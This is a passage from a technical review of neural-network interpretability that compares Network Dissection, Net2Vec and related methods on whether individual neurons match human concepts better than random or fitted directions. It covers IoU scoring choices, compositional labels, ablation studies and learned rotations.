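Later researchers have used both methods as standard baselines. Mikriukov and colleagues compare their own method, LoCE ("local concept embeddings"), with three others: NetDissect, which uses one neuron per concept; Net2Vec, which uses fitted weights for all neurons; and Net2Vec-16, which keeps only the 16 neurons that contribute most. The number 16 comes from Fong and Vedaldi's average peak for objects in AlexNet, and using it for other networks assumes that it suits them too.

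The researchers tested six networks that are much newer than AlexNet. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional classifiers, and YOLOv5 is a convolutional object detector. ViT and SWIN are transformer classifiers, and DETR is a detector that includes a transformer. Transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly. The images came from MS COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday photographs with labels for people, vehicles, animals and, in PASCAL VOC, some other objects. The researchers added 165 pictures of capybaras, which were not in any of the networks' training data.

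LoCE fits a separate set of weights to each image. The resulting masks matched the labels well on that same image. In MobileNetV3, for example, the average IoU was between 0.63 and 0.69 in every layer tested when the weights started at zero. These scores don't measure how well the weights work on new images, so they can't be compared with Fong and Vedaldi's validation scores.

To compare their method with Net2Vec, Mikriukov and colleagues grouped similar sets of weights and averaged each group. They describe the resulting scores as competitive with the older methods, and report that Net2Vec-like methods, which use one set of weights per concept, scored slightly but consistently lower than the group averages. The groups often made sense to a human reader. For example, the weights for "car" fell into separate groups for near, middle-distance and faraway cars. Weights for "car", "bus" and "truck"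 also overlapped in places, partly because people had labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck in some images.

If near and distant cars require different neuron weights, a single fitted combination for "car" is a compromise between them. Net2Vec would then need extra neurons to cover all the variants, even if each variant depended on only a few.

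## Do Network Dissection and Net2Vec contradict each other?

The two results can both be true of the same layer, because they compare neurons with different things. Bau and colleagues found that neurons match concepts better than random directions do. Fong and Vedaldi found that fitted directions usually match concepts better than neurons do.

The papers are closer than their wording suggests, because they test different kinds of linear combination. Net2Vec fits its combinations to labels, while Zhou and colleagues use the axes of a random rotation. Those axes are what they mean when they conclude in a caption that "individual units match concepts better than linear combinations", which sounds like the opposite of Net2Vec's main finding. They also write that, from past experience, they expect a concept to line up with a combination of several neurons in many cases. They measured how well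 single neurons do anyway, because they wanted to know how far the network had separated its concepts.

The 2017 result does conflict with the claim by Szegedy and colleagues, and researchers still treat that dispute as open. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on fitting directions to concepts, cites Bau and colleagues for the view that neurons are special axes and Szegedy and colleagues against it. It assumes that concepts lie along "arbitrary directions" and learns those directions from labels. "Arbitrary" here means that a concept's direction could point anywhere, not that a randomly chosen direction would match a concept, so the assumption is compatible with the 2017 result.

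The papers do disagree if the special-basis hypothesis means that each concept has one neuron that captures it fully. Net2Vec is evidence against that strict version, but Network Dissection's rotation test never established it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, argues that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

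### Starting from an axis or from a concept

| | Network Dissection's rotation test | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Takes an axis and looks for the concept that fits it best | Takes a concept and looks for the weights that detect it |
| Neurons compared with | Random axes | Fitted directions |
| What is fitted | Nothing | Up to 256 weights per concept in conv5 |
| Images that count | All images labelled for the concept's category | Segmentation: only images that contain the concept. Classification: equal numbers with and without it |
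| What is reported | Number of different concepts matched in the layer | Score for each concept on held-out images, and how it changes with the number of neurons |

The two results cover different concepts because Network Dissection looks for a concept to match each neuron, while Net2Vec looks for neurons to match each concept. If no neuron matches "refrigerator", Network Dissection leaves it out of the count. Net2Vec still picks a best neuron for it, records a very low score, and counts the combination of neurons as better even if it scores only slightly higher. Bau's count for AlexNet covered the 72 concepts that neurons matched best, while Net2Vec's segmentation percentages cover 682 concepts, most of which probably never had a neuron that matched them well. Net2Vec could therefore find that most concepts need several neurons even if a few dozen concepts each had a single neuron that matched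 them very well.

Neither paper makes the other's comparison. Network Dissection can't detect concepts represented by groups of neurons. Net2Vec doesn't test random directions, so it can't show whether the best neuron for "dog" is any better than the best of 256 random axes.

### How far a random direction is from a fitted one

A fitted direction and a random direction are both weighted combinations of neurons, but in a layer of 256 neurons they have almost nothing in common. Suppose that some direction detects "dog" perfectly. The cosine between it and a random axis is zero on average, with a typical size of

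1/√256 ≈ 0.06

A full rotation gives 256 random axes. The one closest to the dog direction will usually have an absolute cosine of about 0.19 with it, an angle of 79 degrees. If the layer's activations varied equally in all directions, the dog direction would account for only about 4% (0.19²) of the variation along even that axis.

Drawing more random directions would hardly help. The chance that a random direction in 256 dimensions has a cosine of at least 0.5 with a chosen direction is about 6 in 10¹⁸. At a million draws a second, finding one would take thousands of years. Fitting finds such a direction quickly because it uses the labelled examples to work out which way to change each weight.

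The same geometry shows how both results could come from one layer. Suppose the dog direction gives equal weight to m neurons and none to the rest. Its cosine with each of those m neurons is then 1/√m.

| Neurons that share the weight equally | Cosine between the concept and each of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.25 |
| 28 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 0.06 |

With 16 neurons, each neuron has a higher cosine with the concept (0.25) than the best of 256 random axes (0.19), so a rotation test would favour neurons. The fitted direction could still do far better than any of the 16, since its cosine with the concept could approach 1. This case is close to what Fong and Vedaldi reported, as their average peak for objects was at 16 neurons.

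The neurons' advantage disappears when a concept is spread over about 28 neurons with equal weights. Real weights are uneven, which puts the neuron with the largest weight closer to the concept than in the table, so the advantage could persist when more neurons are involved. The cosines are also only a rough guide to IoU, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others and Net2Vec's segmentation weights apply to yes-or-no values. Still, the calculation shows that a concept can depend on a group of neurons without the neuron axes being arbitrary.

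### What rotation would do to Net2Vec

Net2Vec's classification task would give the same result on any rotated axes if it used all the neurons. It works on the neurons' average activations, and averaging and rotating are both weighted sums, so their order doesn't matter. If Ā is the list of averages, w the list of weights and Q a rotation, then

(Qw) · (QĀ) = w · Ā

For every image, the rotated weights Qw applied to the rotated averages give the same output as before the rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes the same point about a two-layer network with no activation function between the layers, where a single neuron in the first layer could represent anything. Net2Vec's classifier corresponds to the second layer of that network.

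Training wouldn't favour the neurons either. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the classification weights by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so each update is a weighted sum of the training examples' averages. If the weights started at zero and the images came in the same order, the rotated and unrotated classifiers would agree after every step.

The rotation test suggests that rotating the axes would usually make the best single axis for a concept worse but leave the full combination exactly as good, so the combination's lead would grow. Net2Vec would therefore find a lead on both neuron axes and random axes, and a lead alone isn't evidence about whether neurons are special. Comparing the size of the lead before and after a rotation would be informative, but Net2Vec measured it only before.

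Segmentation is different because Net2Vec applies a cut-off to each neuron before adding the neurons together. In the earlier invented layer of 100 neurons, each neuron responds to one concept, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10 across that concept's positions. On the original axes, the dog neuron marks every dog position and nothing else, so its IoU is 1.

After a random rotation, the axis with the largest weight on the dog neuron typically has a weight of about 0.25, and each axis has a cut-off of about 1.6. A dog position can pass a cut-off only if the dog neuron's value there was above 1.6/0.25, or 6.4. About 64% of the dog positions pass no cut-off on any of the 100 axes. They become all zeros, the same as a blank wall, and no choice of weights can tell them apart from it. The best possible IoU for a combination of rotated axes therefore drops to about 0.36.

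Net2Vec's segmentation method applies a cut-off to each neuron's activation before adding the activations up, so it treats the neuron axes as special from the start. If it added them up first and applied a cut-off to the total, the rotation would make no difference. Its scores therefore aren't neutral evidence about whether the neuron axes are special.

### Do small groups of neurons show that the axes are special?

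Net2Vec contains one piece of indirect evidence favouring neurons over random directions. For many concepts, a small group of neurons did about as well as the whole layer. A random basis would usually spread the weights across many more directions.

The squared weights of a concept's direction add up to 1. The table gives the share that the largest few of the 256 would typically hold if the direction were unrelated to the axes.

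| Axes kept, largest weights first | Share of the squared weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 115 | 90% |

The top 16 random axes would capture about a third of the concept's direction. If 16 neurons capture nearly all of it, the neuron axes must be closer to the concept than random axes would be.

This inference could be wrong for two reasons. An early peak in Net2Vec's segmentation scores may occur partly because more weights are harder to fit. A network's neurons also tend to be active together, so many different directions can detect the same concept. Fifty random axes might be enough to find one of them, even though they capture only 64% of any particular direction.

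Small groups of neurons don't always do as well as the whole layer, either. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) fitted detectors in an image network for two concepts, snakes and "high-low frequencies" (places where fine detail borders on coarse detail), and limited how many neurons each detector could use. Detectors with few neurons partly worked for both concepts but fell well short of detectors that used the whole layer. The study didn't try rotated axes, so we can't tell whether the neurons did better than random directions would.

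The direct test is to apply the same limit on the number of axes to neurons and to random directions. Net2Vec's code has a setting that randomly rotates a layer before recording its activations, but Fong and Vedaldi report no results with it.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons in language models, using a dataset of compound words. The researchers selected the 100 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without a given feature. They trained a separate detector on each neuron and kept the 50 best scores on new examples. They then repeated the procedure on randomly weighted mixtures of all the neurons, averaging over five random draws. The single neurons predicted the feature better than the random mixtures.

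They also fitted detectors that could use k axes at a time, for several values of k. This resembles Net2Vec's experiment with small groups, but adds the random control that Net2Vec lacks. For the same k, detectors built from neurons generally had a lower loss on test examples than those built from random mixtures. So in these language models, neurons did better than random directions both one at a time and in small groups.

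The random mixtures weren't a strict rotation, because their axes weren't exactly perpendicular. This matters little for single axes, since each is still a random direction, but it could slightly affect the larger groups. The bigger limitation is that text models differ from AlexNet in many ways. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for Net2Vec's concepts and image networks, so for those the inference from small groups is plausible but untested.

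### Is it fair to compare one neuron with 256 weights?

Net2Vec uses labels to find both the best single neuron for a concept and the best combination of neurons, but fitting the combination relies on them much more. Picking a neuron for "dog" is a choice among 256 options, while fitting a combination requires setting 256 numbers, each to any value, sometimes from only a few dozen pictures.

Scoring on held-out images removes much of this unfairness, because the extra freedom helps little on new images unless the weights capture a pattern that also holds there. The combination's higher scores on some concepts are therefore evidence that the other neurons carry useful information about those concepts.

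Held-out scores are weaker evidence that the network itself combines neurons the way the fitted detector does. A detector for "swimming pool" could work well on new pictures by adding up neurons for blue surfaces, tiles and ladders, even if the network's later layers never combine those neurons. The score can't show whether the network represents the concept or the fitting assembled it from other concepts.

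The choice of concepts may also have made single neurons look worse. When Fong and Vedaldi counted detectors in the style of Network Dissection, they found strong single-neuron detectors for scenes in a GoogLeNet trained on Places. Their segmentation comparison left scenes out, and their classification comparison included scenes but used a weak single-neuron baseline.

### Why the IoU scores aren't comparable

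Net2Vec's code confirms that it computes each IoU only on images that contain the concept. False positives in images without the concept therefore lower a neuron's score in Network Dissection but not in Net2Vec.

How much this matters depends on how common the concept is. In this made-up example, the images with object labels contain a million pixels and each neuron's mask covers 5,000 of them.

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
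|---|---|---|
| Pixels that show the concept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Mask pixels on the concept | 3,000 | 800 |
| Mask pixels elsewhere in the same pictures | 200 | 200 |
| Mask pixels in other pictures | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| IoU by Network Dissection's rule | 0.058 | 0.15 |
| IoU by Net2Vec's rule | 0.060 | 0.67 |

For the common concept, the two rules give nearly the same score, because the neuron's mask is small compared with the concept and the part of the mask outside the concept adds little to the total area. For the rare concept, Net2Vec's rule gives a score more than four times Network Dissection's, even though 84% of the neuron's mask lies outside the concept.

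The difference is also large for labels that cover a whole picture. Fong and Vedaldi left textures out of their main segmentation comparison, but their supplement lists scores for some texture neurons. Neuron 15 in conv5 scored 0.47 for "polka-dotted", 0.42 for "honeycombed", 0.37 for "dotted", 0.32 for "chequered", 0.25 for "perforated" and 0.20 for "studded". In a picture labelled "polka-dotted", every pixel counts as polka-dotted, so the neuron can't mark a wrong one. Its score is the share of the picture it marks, and a neuron that marked every pixel of every picture would score 1.

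We can estimate what Network Dissection's rule would give. It would count the neuron's marks in honeycombed, dotted and other texture pictures against its score for polka dots. If each texture had the same number of pictures, and the neuron marked nothing in the 41 textures not listed, the IoU for "polka-dotted" would be

0.47 / (1 + 0.42 + 0.37 + 0.32 + 0.25 + 0.20) ≈ 0.18

Any marks in the other 41 textures would lower it further.

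In one Net2Vec chart, the Network Dissection-style count requires an IoU above 0.20 from a combination of neurons but only 0.04 from a single neuron. The stricter threshold lowers the count for combinations, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure how much combining neurons helped.

Net2Vec's comparison of scores is safer, because it tests the neuron and the combination on the same images under the same rule. But the combination has 256 weights, so it can benefit more from the lack of a penalty for false alarms on images without the concept. It can detect dogs by using every neuron that responds to furry animals, and most pictures of dogs contain no cat or sheep that it could mistake for one. The classification task provides a partial check, since half of its validation images don't contain the concept. The combination still usually did at least as well as the single neuron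 there, so uncounted false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

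## How far do the results depend on the way they are measured?

Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of activations, gives each neuron one word from a fixed list, and accepts weak matches. Its score depends on these choices, and researchers have challenged each of them. Most of their experiments cover only neurons, so they show how far to trust a label such as "dog" but not whether neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. The main exception is a 2018 ablation study, which removed both neurons and random directions from a network.

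### Most activations never count

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) labelled the activations that Network Dissection ignores. They clustered the non-zero activations of each neuron in the last layer of ResNet18, a classifier, into five ranges. They then searched for the best label for each range, allowing combinations of three concepts such as "black or blue or grey".

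| Range of activations | Average IoU | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the best scores but the least informative labels. Nearly all neurons in that range shared a few labels, mostly lists of colours. An untrained network produced labels of the same kind in every range. La Rosa and colleagues call these default labels. A high IoU can easily arise by chance when both areas are large. If a mask covers a third of all pixels and an unrelated label covers half, their IoU is still about 0.25.

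The upper three ranges almost never had default labels, so a neuron's moderate activations also carry information about concepts. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range, though they warn that this judgement is subjective.

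The network might still use only the highest values. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis on the same method, describes a test for this. If only the highest values matter, masking them should change the network's predictions more than masking lower ones. La Rosa and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that the network uses several ranges of values.

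They didn't test random directions, but their results on DenseNet161 point to a possible bias in the rotation test. The layer they examined has no ReLU, so its neurons can have negative values. Default labels were common near zero and rare at both extremes, so strongly negative values can match concepts too. After ReLU, neurons have no negative values, but a random axis through the same layer still has them, and Network Dissection ignores those values.

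For AlexNet, we can estimate how much counting both ends of each random axis could raise the number of matched concepts. Reversing every axis in a random rotation gives another equally likely rotation, so the negative ends should match about as many concepts as the positive ends. Bau counted 18 concepts for the positive ends, so counting both ends would give about 36 at most, half of the 72 that the neurons matched.

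### One word may not describe a neuron

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU but replaced its single-word labels with logical formulas that combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel that people labelled as water or river, except the blue ones.

They couldn't score every possible formula, so they used a beam search:

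1. Score all single concepts and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then choose the one with the highest IoU.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels neurons with logical formulas that combine several concepts. It tested the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. One neuron was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. Its IoU rose to 0.17 with a ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the closest single word.

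Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful combinations looked odd at first, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which describes a neuron that responds to vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails.

Some of the rise in IoU is automatic. A longer maximum length still allows all the shorter formulas, so the best available score can't fall. Adding a concept with OR also improves the score very easily. Suppose that a formula shares I pixels with the neuron's mask and that the two together cover U pixels. A further concept that doesn't overlap the formula adds i pixels inside the mask and e pixels outside it, so the new score is

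(I + i) / (U + e)

If adding a concept brings in i new pixels inside the neuron's mask and e new pixels outside it, the IoU changes from I/U to (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher whenever i/e is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, a concept improves the score if it adds one pixel inside the mask for every 17 outside. That is about 12 times the rate expected by chance for a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels, but the search can choose from more than a thousand concepts.

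For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues recommend checking other measures alongside IoU. In their comparison, formulas of three concepts had an average IoU of 0.08, against 0.05 for single concepts. But the share of a neuron's mask that fell inside the label rose only from 14% to 15%, so the longer labels explained little more of what the neurons did.

Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds it under the usual restrictions. They found that beam search had missed it in 10–40% of cases that involved overlapping concepts.

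Formulas could change the rotation result, because they might raise the IoU of random axes more than that of neurons. In the earlier invented layer of 100 neurons, a random axis has an IoU of 0.22 with its leading concept and 0.27 with the formula "leading concept OR second concept". The neurons in that layer already have an IoU of 1, so a formula can't raise it. Real neurons mix concepts too, so we can't tell from this example whether they or random axes would gain more. Mu and Andreas searched for formulas only for neurons, and nobody seems to have published the same search for rotated axes.

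### The list of concepts is fixed

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended Network Dissection's list of concepts by having another network label the images. They used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel, and scored neurons against 1,825 concepts. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so a neuron that responds only to the upper half of a bed can get a fitting label.

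With this larger list, the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. But the segmentation network's labels had an average IoU with human labels of only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a neuron's low score may result from errors in those labels rather than a poor match with the concept.

Open-vocabulary methods describe a neuron in free text, without a list of concepts, using image-captioning programs or models trained on both images and text. They can also be used more widely. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, points out that Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's formulas need images with marked regions and are mainly suited to convolutional neurons.

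Free-text labels can describe things that Broden has no label for, such as vertical rails, but their evaluation usually doesn't check where in the image a neuron responds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares evaluation methods from 19 studies. The methods it lists for free-text labels in image networks score whole images, while Network Dissection scores pixels. A neuron that responds to lawns might therefore be labelled "dogs" if most of the dogs in the collection are standing on grass.

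Some evaluations generate new pictures from a neuron's description and check whether the neuron responds to them. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this favours descriptions that are too narrow, because each picture's only label is its prompt. A picture generated from the word "park" may contain a dog, but the evaluation counts it as not containing one.

Broden's fixed list of concepts limits random directions as much as neurons. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden from existing datasets before they ran the rotation test, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour neurons. Free-text descriptions might make the comparison less informative. In the BERT experiment, annotators who could describe any pattern found one about as often for random directions as for neurons. A method that writes descriptions from the images with the highest activations could have the same problem.

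### A neuron can match a concept weakly

Gale and colleagues showed that a neuron whose top images were almost all butterflies could still miss most butterflies. They also compared several measures of how selective AlexNet's neurons are, and the measures gave widely different results.

One measure, class selectivity, compares a neuron's average activation on one category of image, A, with its average on all the others, B:

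selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B)

A neuron with averages of 1.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9. In AlexNet's second-to-last layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons tested scored above 0.9. Yet Gale and colleagues found no neuron in the three layers they examined that responded more strongly to every image of one category than to any image outside that category.

They also measured how well each neuron could detect a category with the best possible cut-off, using "informedness", the share of the category's images above the cut-off minus the share of other images above it. The best neuron scored 0.91, again for monarch butterflies. But even for the neuron with the fewest false alarms, 96% of the images above the cut-off showed something else.

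When a category is rare, a neuron can have high informedness even if most of its selections are false alarms. Suppose a neuron passes its cut-off on 95% of the 1,241 monarchs and 4% of the roughly 720,000 other photographs. Its informedness would be 0.91, but it would select about 1,180 monarchs and 28,800 other photographs, so 96% of its selections would be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to a neuron that Bau and colleagues present as a success. It detects airplanes in their VGG-16 with an IoU of 0.09, and it separated ImageNet's two airplane categories from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so this neuron's informedness is 2 × 0.856 − 1, or about 0.71. The neuron therefore carries a lot of information about airplanes, but it can't be used alone to find them. If both success rates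 were 85.6% and all categories were equally common, about 99% of the pictures it selected would show no airplane.

Gale and colleagues also examined the neurons that Network Dissection scored highest for "bus" in three newer networks. The neurons responded more strongly to buses on average, but for at least one of them, none of the 60 images that activated it most came from ImageNet's bus categories. They conclude that these neurons aren't object detectors. This is a fair objection to the label, but they didn't measure random directions, which might be far less selective.

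### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures by taking a label that fits a neuron well and making it worse in two ways. In one test, they removed half of the label's examples at random, which made it too narrow. In the other, they added random examples until it had twice as many, which made it too broad. A reliable measure should give the altered label a lower score than the original in both tests.

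They ran these tests on image and language models. They also checked how well each measure picks out the right label for neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. A perfect score on that last test would be 1 in the table.

| Measure | Lower score when too narrow | Lower score when too broad | Picking the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that fit the label | 98.7% of neurons | 0% | 0.67 |
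| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Only five of the 18 measures passed both spoiled-label tests, and IoU was one of them. The share of a neuron's top images that fit the label fails because it isn't lowered when the label also fits images outside that top set. For example, if a neuron responds only to pets, all its top images fit both "pet" and "animal", so both labels get a perfect score.

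The raters in the original Network Dissection study judged labels this way, so they may have accepted some that were too broad. The rotation test used IoU, which doesn't have this weakness. Correlation was better at picking the right label, probably because it uses all of a neuron's activations and needs no cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the best cut-off for IoU in each of their experiments, so Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% cut-off might do worse than the table suggests. They didn't score random directions, so a rotation test that used correlation would be useful.

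### Does the network use the neurons that match concepts?

None of these scores measures whether a neuron matters to the network. Mu and Andreas checked how accurate the network was on images that activated each neuron. In their scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher on images that activated neurons with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31).

In a language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the correlation was −0.60. The neurons that were easiest to describe responded to crude clues, such as the word "sleeping" in the second sentence. A neuron with a clear label therefore doesn't necessarily help the network. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* also notes that Mu and Andreas didn't validate how well grounded their explanations are.

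Ablation is a more direct test, in which researchers set a neuron's output to zero and measure what the network can no longer do. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed neurons from a digit reader, a small image classifier and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each neuron's class selectivity, calculated using the formula above, with the damage done by removing that neuron.

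Selective neurons were no more important than others. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit reader and −0.428 in the small classifier. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for the network's output categories, not for concepts such as "snow" or "wheel", and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to such features.

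Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the neurons at once, to compare networks that had memorised wrong labels with networks that had learned from correct ones. The memorising networks were more sensitive to noise and to the removal of neurons. Despite the paper's title, the study never removed random directions, so it doesn't show whether a single neuron matters more than a single random direction, and is evidence only about how much selective neurons matter.

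Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one neuron barely affects a network's overall accuracy, but found large effects on particular categories. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one category out of 365 lowers the overall average by about 0.06 points, so a researcher who measured only overall accuracy would easily miss it.

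More than half of the neurons in conv5 caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one category. More selective neurons caused a larger loss in their worst-hit category, as did neurons with a higher IoU, though that link was weaker. A neuron's IoU scores across Broden also helped predict which category would lose most. A simple classifier trained on three AlexNets picked the right category for 38.7% of the neurons in two others, compared with less than 1% for guessing among 365 categories. Network Dissection's scores therefore reflect something about what the neurons are for.

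Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, which makes their study directly relevant to the 2013 claim. They rotated the layer, set one of the new axes to zero and rotated back. If a is the list of activations and v is the direction, this gives

a′ = a − (v · a)v

When v is a single neuron, the formula sets that neuron to zero. In AlexNet's conv5 and the last layers of a ResNet18, removing a neuron generally lowered accuracy on the worst-affected category more than removing a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give a number for either difference.

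On average, removing a neuron takes away as much squared activation as removing a random direction, because the squared activations at an image position add up to the same total on any full set of perpendicular axes. Neurons therefore don't have an unfair advantage here from being larger. A neuron's squared activation is concentrated in the images that activate it, while a random direction's is usually spread over many more.

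This result doesn't depend on Broden, because it uses only the network's own accuracy. It is good evidence that the network's categories depend on neuron axes differently than on random ones, but on its own it doesn't show that neurons match human concepts better. Removing a neuron that was active on a few categories for reasons nobody could name would cause the same concentrated damage.

Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of neurons from their VGG-16. They ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of a given category. The four most important for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes after the removals, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

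| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The pattern was similar across all 365 categories. Removing a category's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. Each category therefore depends mostly on a small group of neurons. Because the researchers chose each group by how much removing its neurons reduced accuracy, the experiment doesn't test whether one could identify the important neurons from their concept labels alone.

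Their experiment on an image generator does test this. They studied a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings, and removed the 20 neurons whose activation best overlapped with trees in its pictures. This cut the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. So these neurons do what one would predict from the label "tree", although nearly half of the tree area remained after they were removed.

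The researchers also switched on 20 "door" neurons at chosen places in the picture. New doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. The effect of the door neurons depends on what the rest of the network is generating at that spot.

Both experiments show that labelled neurons can be useful for understanding and controlling a network. The main paper reports no equivalent test with random directions for either network, so these experiments help us judge how good the labels are, but not whether neurons are better axes than random directions. They also can't show whether 20 directions fitted to "tree" would have removed more of the trees than the 20 neurons did.

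## Can a search find axes that match concepts better than neurons do?

Random rotations can't show whether neurons are the best axes, so researchers have searched for better ones, sometimes using labels and sometimes not. Several searches found axes that score higher than neurons. The size of the gain depends heavily on the measure, and on some measures the axes found barely differ from random ones.

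### A rotation learned without labels

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for a better rotation of the axes without using labels. They noted that many concepts exclude one another. For example, a spot on a red car isn't white or part of a plane or the sky. If each axis detected one concept, each image position would therefore activate only a few axes, so they looked for perpendicular axes with that property.

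Each axis i has a direction wᵢ of length 1 and a cut-off bᵢ. If x is the list of neuron values at one position, the axis gives

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ · x − bᵢ) / Mᵢ)

As in Net2Vec, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Mᵢ sets how gradually yᵢ rises around the cut-off. The search adjusts the directions and cut-offs to make a weighted sum of four terms as small as possible:

- **Sparsity.** Divide each yᵢ by the sum over all axes to get its share qᵢ, then compute the entropy, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. Three axes with the values 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57, while three equal values give 1.58.
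- **Strong activation.** The values 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 have the same shares as the first example, and so the same entropy, but no axis is clearly active. The term −Σ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ separates the two cases, because it is 0.57 for the first and 3.89 for the second.
- **Use of every axis.** If one axis responded everywhere and the others nowhere, the result would be perfectly sparse but useless. This term grows when an axis is active at too few positions.
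- **Wide margin.** The term 1/M favours a large gap between positions that activate an axis and positions that don't.

Doumanoglou and colleagues ran the search on Broden's images, starting from the neuron axes. They then used Network Dissection to label the new axes on one part of Broden, and measured each axis's IoU with its label on another part.

They summarised a set of axes with two scores. The total score adds up the IoUs of all the axes. The unique score counts each concept only once, using its best-matching axis. For example, if two axes match "dog" with IoUs of 0.20 and 0.15, a third matches "road" with 0.10 and a fourth matches "sky" with 0.05, the total score is 0.50 and the unique score is 0.35. Neither score needs a threshold like Network Dissection's 0.04. The unique score is more like the count that fell when Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet.

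In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the new axes had higher total and unique scores than the neurons. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, their total score was much higher but their unique score was about the same, so they matched concepts more closely or more often without matching many more distinct concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues also report improvements for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. They present all these scores as charts.

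The comparison somewhat favors the new axes because the search learned their cut-offs, while each neuron had a fixed cut-off that marks its top 0.5% of activations. The fixed cut-off limits a neuron's IoU on large concepts, while an axis with a learned cut-off can mark more of them and score higher. Some of the gain may therefore come from the cut-offs and not from the rotation. Learned cut-offs don't guarantee a better score, though. When the researchers left out the term that keeps every axis in use, the new axes had a much lower total score than the neurons in both networks they tested.

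### Axes fitted to labels

Labels allow a more direct search. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) fitted one direction to each of 660 objects and parts in Broden. Each direction belongs to a classifier that predicts whether the concept is present at a given position in an image. They trained the classifiers with 20 negative examples for every positive one, and in five rounds they picked out especially informative negatives for further training. Their method uses the neurons' actual values, whereas Net2Vec's segmentation method first converts each value to yes or no.

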